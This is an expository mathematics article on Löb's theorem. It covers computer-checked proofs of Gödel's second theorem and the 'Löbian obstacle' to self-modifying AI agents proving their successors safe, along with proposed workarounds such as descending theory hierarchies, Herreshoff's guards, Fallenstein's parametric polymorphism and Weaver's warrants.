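Lawrence Paulson produced the 2015 proof mentioned earlier, the first computer-checked proof of Gödel's second theorem. He used Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. The project began when a logician suggested that nobody had ever proved the theorem rigorously. Paulson came to sympathise with that view after finding that most published proofs have substantial gaps (Paulson 2021, *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*). The finished version has almost 12,400 lines, about 7,700 for Gödel's first theorem and 4,600 for the second. It took him roughly a year of the time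 left over from teaching and administration.

Paulson used a theory of finite sets instead of PA. It is as strong as PA, but it makes lists and formulas easier to describe and avoids the number theory behind Gödel's coding. Even so, much of the project went into proving facts that no textbook would stop to prove. The formal theory describes substitution as a relation between codes, so Paulson had to prove inside the theory that substituting into a given term has only one result. That took nearly 500 lines. Another "seemingly obvious" fact, that substituting into a compound term means substituting into each of its parts, took nearly 150 lines. After this groundwork, the diagonal lemma itself needed only 25 more lines, but they were tricky. In the formula that corresponds to β above, the same variable occurs once inside quotation and once outside it, and confusing the two ruins the proof.

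D3 was difficult for a different reason. The natural proof starts with the simplest formulas and works up to complex ones, but the parts of a sentence often contain variables, and "x is a member of y" can't be provable or unprovable until x and y have values. Paulson therefore had to prove something more general about formulas whose variables have been replaced by names for their values. Textbooks usually handle this with a special typeface. Paulson spent weeks working out what the main source meant by "constant term", and found that Boolos's textbook *The Logic of Provability* makes a false statement about which variables occur in such formulas. The simplest case, membership, took almost 340 lines.

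With all this in place, Löb's theorem was easy to add to Paulson's work. Bailitis (2024) did so in *Löb's Theorem*, using essentially the derivation in the table. Bailitis and colleagues, who presented the result in Glasgow in June 2025, count about 100 lines, 60 of them for the theorem itself.

They had hoped to avoid repeating Paulson's work in a second proof assistant, Rocq. Gödel's first theorem has a shortcut, an axiom that supplies a formula for any computable function, so nobody has to construct one. The formula gives the right answer for each particular number, but PA may not be able to prove anything general about it. For example, with the function that adds 1, PA proves for each number n that the formula holds of n and n + 1, but the axiom doesn't guarantee that PA proves the single statement that the formula holds of x and x + 1 *for every x*. Löb's theorem needs a provability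 formula about which PA can prove general laws such as D2 and D3, so the axiom isn't enough. Their Rocq proof of the theorem assumes the derivability conditions. They also built a provability formula by hand, in an extended version of PA, and checked D1 and D2 for it, but had not yet done D3.

By then a complete proof within arithmetic existed. Saitou and Noguchi finished proving Gödel's second theorem in the proof assistant Lean in September 2024, without AI-generated code, and describe the work in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026). Writing out derivations inside arithmetic would have meant handling "a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system". They avoided most of this by showing that the required statements hold in every structure that satisfies the axioms. A standard theorem of logic then guarantees that the axioms prove them.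 Löb's theorem followed directly, both as a rule and in its internal form. Their version covers every system of arithmetic whose axioms a machine can recognise and which includes a weak part of PA that allows induction only for simple formulas.

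## Why does the theorem trouble an agent that builds its successor?

The link between Löb's theorem and AI comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. They developed it partly at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper is about agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) that can rewrite their own code.

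Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat rewriting an agent as building a second one, with the old version as the parent and the new version as its successor. The reasoning is the same whether the successor runs on the parent's hardware or on another machine. Even leaving the code unchanged counts as building an identical successor.

They wanted a parent that can approve a successor of its own design, which can approve another, and so on without end. They call such a parent a tiling agent because its design repeats like tiles on a floor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) also say that a property "tiles" if agents keep it over time.

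### An agent that acts only on proof

The agent in the model has a goal, a set of possible acts and a formal system T, which is at least as strong as PA and can express statements about the agent's surroundings. The agent performs an act only after proving in T that the act is "safe", meaning that it will either reach the goal or leave things as they were. If the agent finds no proof, it does nothing.

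Suppose the agent's task involves two registers, places in a computer's memory that each hold a number. The agent earns 20 dollars if it sets them to two numbers with sum 8 and product 12, loses 1000 dollars if it sets them to any other pair, and earns nothing if it leaves them alone. A guess is therefore worth making only if it is more than 98% likely to be right.

The numbers 2 and 6 add up to 8 and multiply to 12. An agent that finds them can prove both facts in T, much as PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, and can then write the numbers into the registers. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proofs are about numbers and not about other proofs.

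Suppose the agent can also build a successor that is better at solving equations, and leave the registers to it. Building a successor is an act like any other, so the agent must first prove that doing so is safe.

In his post announcing the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explains that testing a successor on some problems, though easier than proving it safe, isn't good enough because a test leaves some chance of a disastrous mistake, and each rewrite adds a new chance. If every rewrite had a 1% chance of corrupting the agent's goal, the chance of at least one corruption in a hundred rewrites would be 63%. Proofs don't accumulate risk like this if their axioms are true. Yudkowsky concedes that logic is a poor fit for most of the outside world, but a computer chip is predictable enough for proofs about code to make sense.

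### The Vingean principle

The parent could try to work out everything the successor will do and check each act, but if it succeeded, it would have solved the problem itself and would have no use for the successor. In the register example, the parent would calculate that the successor will write 2 and 6, then confirm that this pair is correct.

According to the Vingean principle, an agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms. MIRI's *New report* (2015) argues that if the agent could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the principle after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of something smarter than they are.

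*Vinge's Principle*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as it does by making those moves. So people who write a program that plays better than any human lose the ability to predict its moves, even as they become more confident that it will win.

A person could in principle predict Deep Blue's every move by doing its calculations with pen and paper, as a reader's comment under the article objects, but this would take far too long to be useful. A parent that simulates its successor in full also gains nothing by building it. Even with enough time, the parent often couldn't run the right simulation, because the successor will receive information that the parent doesn't have yet.

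Under the principle, the parent's proof in the model may contain general statements such as "for every act b, if the successor does b, then b is safe", but not predictions such as "the successor will write 2 and 6".

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* illustrates the difference with two military systems. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An AI general running an entire war would be harder to verify, because much of its value would lie in strategies that nobody had thought of in advance. A 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, still describes the problem as how agents might justify trusting successors that they cannot fully simulate.

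### Where the parent's argument fails

The parent can't predict the successor's acts, but it can read the successor's code. Suppose the successor has the same design as the parent. It uses the same system T, and its code allows an act only after a proof checker has accepted a proof in T that the act is safe. The parent would like to argue as follows:

1. For every act b, if the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe. (The parent learns this from the code.)
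2. For every act b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So for every act b, if the successor does b, then b is safe.
4. If the successor does nothing, things stay as they were.
5. So building the successor is safe.

This argument satisfies the Vingean principle, since it doesn't refer to any particular act. It is also the argument a human engineer would give for the design. But the parent has to carry it out in T, and T can't prove line 2.

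In symbols, line 2 is □safe(b) → safe(b), for every b. These are instances of the soundness schema, with □ standing for provability in T. Suppose T did prove line 2. A general statement implies each of its instances, so T also proves that if "every act is safe" has a proof, then for each act b, "b is safe" has a proof. By line 2, it would follow that every act is safe. T would therefore prove this:

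If "every act is safe" is provable, then every act is safe.

This has the form □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem T proves φ, the statement that every act is safe. In the register example, one possible act is to write 3 and 5. These numbers have the right sum, but T proves that their product is 15, so it also proves that writing them is *not* safe. T would then be inconsistent.

T proves that writing 3 and 5 is unsafe, so line 2 for this act amounts to the claim that T contains no proof that the act is safe. But a consistent system never proves that a sentence is unprovable in that system. The parent therefore can't prove that its successor won't find a "proof" that 3 × 5 = 12, write 3 and 5, and lose 1000 dollars.

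If T is consistent, this will never happen. The parent has no evidence that T is inconsistent, but it can't use that lack of evidence to prove that T is consistent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the parent has to establish that its successor's theory is consistent, because a successor with an inconsistent theory could prove that any action achieves the goal.

This is the Löbian obstacle. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the inference one would like an agent to make about a successor that reasons similarly: "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well". An agent that acts only on proof can't make this inference because it can't prove that its own reasoning is sound. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this as one of two formal obstacles to AI that repeatedly improves itself.

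When the goal is as simple as the one for the registers, the parent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor whose code adds and multiplies the two numbers before writing them. The parent can then prove that the successor writes only correct pairs, without relying on the soundness of T. The obstacle matters for goals that no such calculation can check, where a proof is the only guarantee that an act is safe.

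### The same gap in other designs

The obstacle doesn't depend on the details of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule for acting. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent with a default act, such as doing nothing. One component, the suggester, proposes a different act, along with a proof that the act's expected result is at least as good as the default's. A second component, the verifier, checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the suggester, however clever it is. If the proof is valid, the agent performs the suggested act. Otherwise it performs the default.

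People who believe that T proves only truths can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to approve a successor of the same design by the same argument. The agent can't, because the argument assumes that T proves only truths. If T did prove the required statement, by Löb's theorem it would also prove that *every* possible act is at least as good as the successor's default, so the default would have to be the worst option available.

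They find the same gap in the Gödel machine, an earlier design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Gödel machine runs an ordinary program to deal with its surroundings while it searches for a better one. It switches only when it has a proof that the new program will earn more reward. It can't prove that a new version using the same theory is consistent, so it can't approve the switch on the grounds that the new version reasons soundly.

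Gödel machines also have a stranger problem. To approve any switch, the machine must prove that switching is strictly better than carrying on as it is. If it carries on, it will keep acting on proofs in its present theory. If that theory were inconsistent, the machine could accept a proof in favour of any plan, and by luck that plan might be the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any alternative is better than carrying on.

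The model in *a simple model of the loebstacle* replaces proofs about expected results with a short game. There is an endless line of agents, each using PA, and each has three options:

- "Quit" ends the game with a payoff of 0.
- "Explode" ends it with a payoff of −10.
- "Continue" earns a small bonus and adds whatever the next agent's choice brings. The bonuses are 1, ½, ¼ and so on.

If every agent continues, the total approaches 2, so that is the best outcome. To choose, an agent goes through claims of the form "this option earns at least so much", starting with the largest amounts, and acts on the first one it can prove.

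Suppose the next agent's search begins with the claim that exploding earns at least −5. The claim is false, so if PA is consistent, the next agent finds no proof and moves on. But the present agent can't prove that the next one will find no proof, because that would amount to proving that PA is consistent. So it can't rule out an explosion, and can't prove that continuing will earn more than −9. It can prove that quitting earns 0, so it quits, even though the next agent would not have exploded.

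The result depends heavily on the order in which the agents consider claims about their actions. If every agent starts with a suitable claim about continuing, Löb's theorem itself gives a proof that they all continue. This is a fragile basis for trust because it fails if an agent has to consider "Explode" before it reaches a correct claim about "Continue".

### Each agent builds a weaker one

A parent can avoid the obstacle if its successor uses a weaker system. Let T+1 be T with axioms for T's soundness added, much as PA⁺ extends PA. For each property φ that the language can express, the new axiom is that, for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n). An agent that uses T+1 can build a successor that acts only on proofs in T. Line 2 of the parent's argument is now about provability in T, and it follows from the new axioms.

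T+2 adds the same kind of axioms about T+1, and T+3 adds them about T+2. Here is the chain for an agent that starts with T+3:

| Agent's system | Newest axioms | System its successor can use | Successors still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| T+3 | Whatever T+2 proves is true | T+2 | 3 |
| T+2 | Whatever T+1 proves is true | T+1 | 2 |
| T+1 | Whatever T proves is true | T | 1 |
| T | None | None by this argument | 0 |

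Each approval covers the rest of the chain. The agent with T+3 knows that its successor will act only on proofs in T+2, and the successor might prove that it is safe to build a third agent. The last agent has no axioms about the soundness of T, so it can still act on its own proofs but can't use this argument to approve another version of itself. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, the first agent uses the seventh system in such a series, built on the standard axioms of set theory, and can rewrite itself only seven times.

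The successors also lose mathematical ability, which is the opposite of what self-improvement should do. If T is PA, an agent with T+1 can prove Goodstein's theorem, but the successor it builds cannot, even with faster hardware and better ways of searching for proofs.

The parent can't choose a stronger system for its successor either, at least if it has to trust that system about every kind of statement. T+1 proves everything T proves. So if T could prove that all of T+1's theorems are true, it could prove the same about its own theorems, which Löb's theorem rules out.

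Starting higher up makes the chain longer, but it still ends. A natural choice is T+ω, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. This theory combines the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on for every finite number. An agent that uses T+ω can trust T+n for any finite n, but by Löb's theorem it can't trust T+ω itself.

So when this agent builds its first successor, it has to choose a particular finite n. If it chooses a million, the chain has a million further steps. Every ordinal below ω is finite, so it can't choose "one less than ω". Going on to T+ω+1 or to much larger ordinals only delays the problem, because each successor needs a smaller ordinal than its parent, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends.

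### Proofs in hand and proofs that merely exist

The obstacle concerns only proofs that the parent hasn't seen. If the successor hands over a proof, the parent can check it line by line. It then has its own proof of the statement and doesn't need to assume that T is sound. For example, a successor could send back the numbers 2 and 6, with short proofs that their sum is 8 and their product is 12. The parent could check the proofs and write the numbers into the registers, even if it knew nothing about where the numbers came from.

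In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver describes a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own formal system. The machine may perform a certain act once it has established a statement A. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, so it knows that A is provable (□A). But it needs A itself before it may act, and it can't infer A from □A. Oddly, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it knows in advance that the check will succeed.

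Sometimes even this isn't feasible. Weaver points out that a machine might have a short proof that A is provable, and even a procedure that would certainly produce a proof of A, although that proof is too long for any computer to write out. In this case there is no assistant, and the machine could in principle produce the proof that it can't rely on.

The designers could deal with both of these cases by changing the licence to let the machine act on a proof of □A as well as on a proof of A. But the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. A is true either way, so the machine ought to be free to act, but neither version of the licence allows it to.

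Building a successor that acts on its own is harder still. An assistant reports one statement at a time, and the machine can check the proof of each one. A parent that hands over control has to approve all its successor's possible judgements at once, before the proofs behind them exist. If the agent is rewriting itself, the old version will be gone by the time there are proofs to check.

Weaver suggests that one could restrict the second agent to proving theorems and leave the decisions to the first. For an agent that modifies itself, this would mean barring it from changing parts of its own code. That restores the easier problem, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to understand an agent that can replace any part of itself.

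### What a solution would have to provide

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask for four things:

- **Unending tiling.** An agent should be able to approve a successor with similar goals and no less reasoning power, and the chain should be able to go on forever. The descending systems fail on both counts.
- **Coherent general beliefs.** If an agent proves that, for every number n, it can prove A(n), then it should also be able to prove the single statement that A(n) holds for every n.
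- **Trust on reflection.** If an agent proves that it would reach a conclusion, it should be able to rely on the conclusion without going through all the steps.
- **Equal trust in an outside copy.** If an agent finds another agent in its surroundings that reasons exactly as it does, it should give that agent's conclusions the same weight as its own.

Weaver's machine with an assistant lacks the last of these, and the machine with the very long proof lacks trust on reflection.

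Weaver proves that no consistent formal system with PA's strength can satisfy the request for coherent general beliefs as stated. Let A(n) be the statement "n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1". The system can prove that, for every n, it has a proof of A(n), by considering two cases. If n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, then a finite calculation shows this and gives a proof of A(n). If n does code such a proof, then the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).

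A system with coherent general beliefs would go on to prove that A(n) holds for every n. This would amount to proving its own consistency, because "A(n) holds for every n" means that the system never proves 0 = 1. By Gödel's second theorem, the system would then be inconsistent.

Goodstein's theorem is another example, since PA proves that each of its cases is provable but doesn't prove the theorem itself. Weaver still thinks an agent that knows every A(n) is provable can reasonably act as if it had proved the general statement. The formal system then needs to prove less, because the agent may act without a proof of the general statement. Permission to act on A after proving □A would not be enough, since the agent may have no proof, or prospect of one, that the general statement is provable.

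## Can an agent that relies on strict proof avoid the obstacle?

An agent that starts with T+3 can build only three more generations, because the number falls by one with each generation and stops at zero. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore also looked at sequences of systems whose numbers rise, so that no agent is the last.

### A sequence that fails

Let S₀ be PA with added axioms for the soundness of another system, S₁. For every property φ and every number x, S₀ has the axiom "if S₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)". S₁ is PA with the same kind of axioms about S₂, S₂ has them about S₃, and so on forever. An agent that uses S₀ could approve a successor that uses S₁, which could approve one that uses S₂. All the systems have the same form, so the successors don't seem to get weaker.

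The definition looks circular because describing S₀ requires describing S₁, which requires describing S₂, and so on. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof, mainly by Will Sawin, that exactly one sequence of systems fits a definition of this kind.

Unfortunately, every system in the sequence is inconsistent. The reason is that anyone can copy a proof from one system into the next:

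1. Suppose S₀ has a proof of 0 = 1. Add 1 to every system number in it. Axioms about S₁ become axioms about S₂, which belong to S₁, so the result is a proof of 0 = 1 in S₁.
2. The copying is mechanical, so S₀ can prove that it works: if S₀ proves 0 = 1, then S₁ proves 0 = 1.
3. By one of S₀'s axioms, if S₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.
4. So S₀ proves "if S₀ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
5. By Löb's theorem, S₀ proves 0 = 1.

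Copying this proof upwards gives a proof of 0 = 1 in S₁, then in S₂, and so on.

Adding 1 could spoil a proof that uses a fact about a particular system number, such as that 1 is odd. Another argument needs no copying. Let E be the sentence "every system in the sequence is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves E. Each Sₙ contains PA, so it proves that Sₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. Its axioms also imply that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Sₙ is inconsistent. This holds for every n, so E is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA proves □E → E and, by Löb's theorem, E. Each Sₙ therefore proves both that Sₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent, so every system in the sequence is inconsistent.

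This happens even though no system has axioms about itself, which may seem surprising. The forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* compares a similar sequence, built from truth predicates, with Yablo's paradox. That paradox concerns an endless list of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are false, so no sentence refers to itself. If one of them were true, all the later ones would be false. But then the next one would also be true, because every sentence after it would be false. This is a contradiction, so every sentence on the list must be false. But then the first one is true, because all the later ones are false.

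A program can, however, list an endless sequence of consistent systems, each of which proves that the next is consistent, and all of them can even be sound. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed this in answer to a question from Gaifman, as Łełyk and Walsh (2025) recount in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. But PA cannot prove, for any such sequence, that *every* system in it proves the next one consistent, whereas it can prove this for the failed sequence just from the form of the axioms. So a repair has to give each agent grounds to trust the next without letting any agent prove that these grounds hold throughout the sequence.

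### Herreshoff's guard

Herreshoff's repair attaches a condition to the axioms of each system. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation for most of mathematics. The new axioms of Sₙ are:

If ψ(n), then whatever Sₙ₊₁ proves is true.

For example, S₅ fully trusts S₆ provided that 5 does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. PA can check this condition by decoding the number 5. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the check succeeds for every number, so each agent can prove that its own condition holds and approve its successor.

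The copying argument is no longer valid. To show that copying always works, S₀ would have to prove that the guards never fail, which means proving ψ(n) for every n. That is the same as proving that ZF is consistent. ZF is much stronger than PA, and none of these systems can prove it consistent.

That blocks one route to a contradiction, but there might be others. The following argument rules them out:

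1. Work in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction.
2. The guard of Sₙ is false, and a calculation shows this. So the extra axioms of Sₙ add nothing, and Sₙ proves exactly what PA proves.
3. With PA for T, Sₙ then amounts to T, Sₙ₋₁ to T+1, Sₙ₋₂ to T+2, and so on up to S₀. ZF proves that every system in this finite hierarchy is consistent.
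4. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then S₀ is consistent. Equivalently, if S₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent.
5. Now leave ZF, and suppose that S₀ really is inconsistent. ZF can check the proof of the contradiction, so by line 4 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF is then inconsistent.

Therefore, if ZF is consistent, so is S₀. It follows that S₁ is consistent too. S₀ proves that S₁ is consistent, so if S₁ had a proof of a contradiction, S₀ would also prove that this proof exists, and S₀ would be inconsistent. The same argument applies to S₂ and each later system.

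Logicians already knew this method. According to Łełyk and Walsh, Albert Visser constructed a sequence of consistent systems in 1988, each with axioms for the soundness of the next. Their version of Visser's proof uses ZF in the same way.

### Why the agent believes that ZF is inconsistent

The repair has a strange side effect. S₀ can't prove that all the guards hold, but it can work out what would follow if they did. The conditions would then make no difference, and the argument against the unguarded sequence would apply. So S₀ proves that if every guard holds, there is a contradiction. It follows that some guard fails, and S₀ proves this:

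Some number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF.

If ZF is consistent, this is false. S₀ also proves, for each particular number, that it does *not* code such a proof. As with PA and the false axiom □(0 = 1), the combination is consistent because the "number" that codes the proof can be an extra element beyond the ordinary numbers.

Even one false belief about set theory could lead an agent to make a bad decision. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that ZF is inconsistent, and a program searches for a contradiction in ZF and stops when it finds one. The agent can prove that the program will stop, so it could stake everything on that.

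Fallenstein and Soares also describe a more ordinary failure, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it decides to wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

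This reasoning needs only enough trust in the next version of the agent, which Herreshoff's systems provide. These systems also prove a false theorem, that the guard fails at some step. At that step the agent could no longer trust its successor and would have to press the button itself, so waiting until then looks reasonable, but no ordinary number corresponds to such a step. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how set theory avoids the paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

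A better guard wouldn't remove the falsehood. A system is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a machine can check the rest. Łełyk and Walsh report that Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent systems, each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent. Every sound system is 2-consistent, and axioms for a system's full soundness imply that the system is 2-consistent. So if each system on an endless computable list has such axioms for the next, the systems can't all be sound. Łełyk and Walsh construct sequences of 2-consistent systems that no program can list, but an agent couldn't use one to work out its successors' axioms.

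### Trust limited to what never happens

One can keep the systems sound by trusting successors about fewer things. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a construction worked out with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. The systems R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on have the same kind of guard, but each has only one extra axiom:

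If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then Rₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If set theory is consistent, then so are all these systems, by an argument like the one above. The extra axioms are therefore true, and since PA is sound, the systems prove only truths.

Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for some goals. Suppose the goal is "the world is never destroyed", and a machine could check, for each time t, whether the world still exists at t. If the goal fails, it fails at some particular time, and Rₙ₊₁ can prove this by calculation. So if Rₙ₊₁ had also proved that the goal would be met, it would be inconsistent. An agent that knows Rₙ₊₁ is consistent can therefore trust Rₙ₊₁'s proofs that goals of this kind will be met.

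"Someone eventually presses the button" is a different kind of goal. If nobody ever presses it, the failure can't be detected at any single time, so the agent can't rely on its successor's proof that the button will be pressed.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that collect rewards over time. Each reward is between 0 and 1, and later rewards carry less weight, so that the total is finite. The agent needs to prove that plan A earns at least as much in total as plan B. This is equivalent to proving that, for any times t and u, A's rewards up to t plus the maximum possible reward after t are at least B's rewards up to u. If the rewards and weights are computable fractions, a machine can check this for each pair of times, so the agent can trust a successor's proof that it holds for all of them.

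These successors do lose some mathematical ability, since Rₙ proves that Rₙ₊₁ is consistent and Rₙ₊₁ does not prove its own consistency. But logicians often measure a system's strength by an ordinal, and by that measure the loss eventually stops. The ordinals never increase along the sequence and can't decrease forever, so from some point on they are all the same.

### Safe for an unknown number of steps

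In Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", parent and successor use exactly the same system. Call it K. It consists of PA, a new symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) for some unspecified number, and these axioms, in which □ means "provable in K":

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1))

Under this axiom, if κ is greater than 0 and K proves that κ has a certain property, then κ − 1 has that property. When φ, the formula for the property, doesn't contain κ, the axiom is an instance of K's own soundness schema with the added condition κ > 0. By Löb's theorem, K would be inconsistent if it could prove κ > 0, but it can't.

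To show that K is sound, we can prove by induction that all its theorems are true *whatever* number κ stands for:

- Let κ be 0. The condition κ > 0 is false, so all the new axioms are true. The other axioms are those of PA, so every theorem is true.
- Suppose that every theorem of K is true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. The new axioms state that if K proves φ(κ), then φ(n). But if K proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true by our supposition. So the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and every theorem is true as well.

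The parent can now approve a successor with the same design. Each agent performs an act only if K proves that the act is safe for κ steps. The parent reasons in K:

1. If the successor does b, then K proves that b is safe for κ steps.
2. If κ > 0, it follows from the axioms that b is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. Building the successor takes one step, during which nothing goes wrong. So if κ > 0, building it is safe for 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps.
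4. If κ = 0, there are no steps to worry about.
5. So building the successor is safe for κ steps.

The successor can use the same argument to build a third agent, and so on without end.

We can see that the plan is safe forever, because K proves that it is safe for κ steps and K's theorems are true for every value of κ. The agent can't draw this conclusion. If K could prove in general that whatever it proves about κ holds for every number, it would prove its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. K can't even prove that κ isn't 0, so as far as the agent can prove, its guarantee might cover no steps at all.

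It is hard to say what such an agent would believe about κ, or why it should care about safety for that many steps. In at least one formal version, the agents still lose mathematical strength along the way. But K has a clear advantage over Herreshoff's systems because it proves no false statement about the ordinary numbers. So the agents can't all put off pressing the button because K proves that someone will press it, since that statement would then be false.

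Limiting the length of proofs, unlike limiting the number of steps, does not avoid the obstacle. A real agent can search only for proofs up to some length, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem that applies even if the agent trusts only those proofs. Roughly, suppose that for every k a system proves "if the claim p(k) has a proof within a certain length, then p(k) is true", where the permitted length grows fast enough with k. Then the system proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k, so if these claims are false, the system is unsound.

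### Weaver's logic of warranted assertion

Weaver changes what counts as permission to act. His starting point is the philosophical idea of a warrant, a perfect rational justification for asserting something. Let W(A) mean "A has a warrant". A warrant is any conclusive argument, so it doesn't have to be a proof in one fixed system. Most of the rules for W are unsurprising. For example, if "A implies B" and A both have warrants, then so does B, and if A(n) has a warrant for each number n, then so does "A(n) for every n". There is also a rule called capture:

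A → W(A)

Weaver leaves out the reverse, W(A) → A, because adopting it would mean accepting every warrant at once, including those that depend on the principle itself, which would be circular. He also drops the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") for statements that contain W.

These omissions keep the logic consistent. Let L be equivalent to "L has no warrant". If L held, it would have a warrant by capture, and it would also have none. So L is false. In ordinary logic, it would follow that L has a warrant, and the rule W(L) → L would then make L both true and false. Weaver's logic allows neither step. It can prove only that if L has a warrant, then so does a contradiction.

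Weaver adds W to a system of arithmetic, together with an axiom that the other axioms have warrants. The extended system can then prove that *all* its theorems have warrants, by going through any proof line by line. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system proves □A → W(A), not □A → A. If the original axioms are true, the extended system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or that a false statement of arithmetic has a warrant. Consistent axioms aren't enough. If we start from PA with the false axiom □(0 = 1), the extended system proves that 0 = 1 has a warrant.

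Weaver then adds a rule that any action the machine may take given A, it may also take given W(A). The machine with an assistant may therefore act on a proof without checking it. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine infers □A and then W(A). The same inference works for proofs too long to write out. If the machine proves "A is true or A is provable", it can infer that A has a warrant in either case. From "A(n) is provable for every n", it can infer that "A(n) for every n" has a warrant.

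When a successor acts on its own, the parent can prove only that the successor's acts *have a warrant* for being safe. If the successor itself acts on warrants, the parent gets a warrant for a warrant, and another layer builds up with every generation. Weaver's solution is to let the first agent act if it proves that the goal has κ₁ layers of warrant, the second if it proves κ₂ layers, and so on, where each number is exactly one greater than the next:

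κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

No natural numbers satisfy all these equations, since natural numbers can't keep decreasing by 1 forever. Yet the equations are consistent, because a proof can use only finitely many of them, and any finite set of them has a solution.

All these agents use the same formal system, and each can approve the next. But the permissions no longer follow Weaver's own rule that W(A) permits whatever A permits. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it has any standard solution. So warrants work well for advice from an assistant, but the logic needs an unknown number much like Fallenstein's κ to handle a successor that acts.

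### Giving up part of arithmetic

Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply only to systems with enough arithmetic, so an agent could try using a weaker system. The logician Dan Willard designed systems that prove their own consistency. Each has an axiom stating that there is no proof of 0 = 1 from its axioms, *including this one*. Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, so the difficult part is weakening arithmetic enough to prevent this.

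Willard removes the axiom that any two numbers have a product. The resulting systems can still express facts about multiplication in terms of division, for example that 12 divided by 3 is 4, but they can't prove that a product always exists. This matters because the usual proof of Gödel's theorem turns proofs into longer proofs with far larger code numbers, and the systems can't prove that such large numbers exist. Some of them can still prove translations of every theorem of PA that attributes a checkable property to all numbers.

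Systems that can prove their own consistency are more limited than they might seem. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) reports that Pudlák and Solovay, building on work by Nelson and by Wilkie and Paris, found that Gödel's second theorem holds for most systems that use ordinary deduction, even without the principle of induction. Willard's systems that keep addition prove only that a restricted style of proof, called semantic tableaux, never leads to a contradiction. To cover ordinary proofs with modus ponens, Willard also gave up the axiom that every number has a next one.

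This is a serious drawback for an agent that plans ahead, since it could no longer assume that every moment has a next moment. The agent also gains only consistency, and a consistent system can still prove that a harmful act is safe.

### Giving up a rule of belief

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) considers agents that have beliefs instead of proofs. Logicians describe such agents with modal logics in which a symbol B means "the agent believes that". The most common versions include counterparts of the three derivability conditions. The agent believes every theorem of the logic (D1) and draws the consequences of its beliefs (D2), and whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it (D3). If the agent can also think about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to its beliefs.

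The result is worse for beliefs than for PA. The usual logic of belief assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction. By D1, the agent believes this about itself, so it believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true". By Löb's theorem, it then believes a contradiction.

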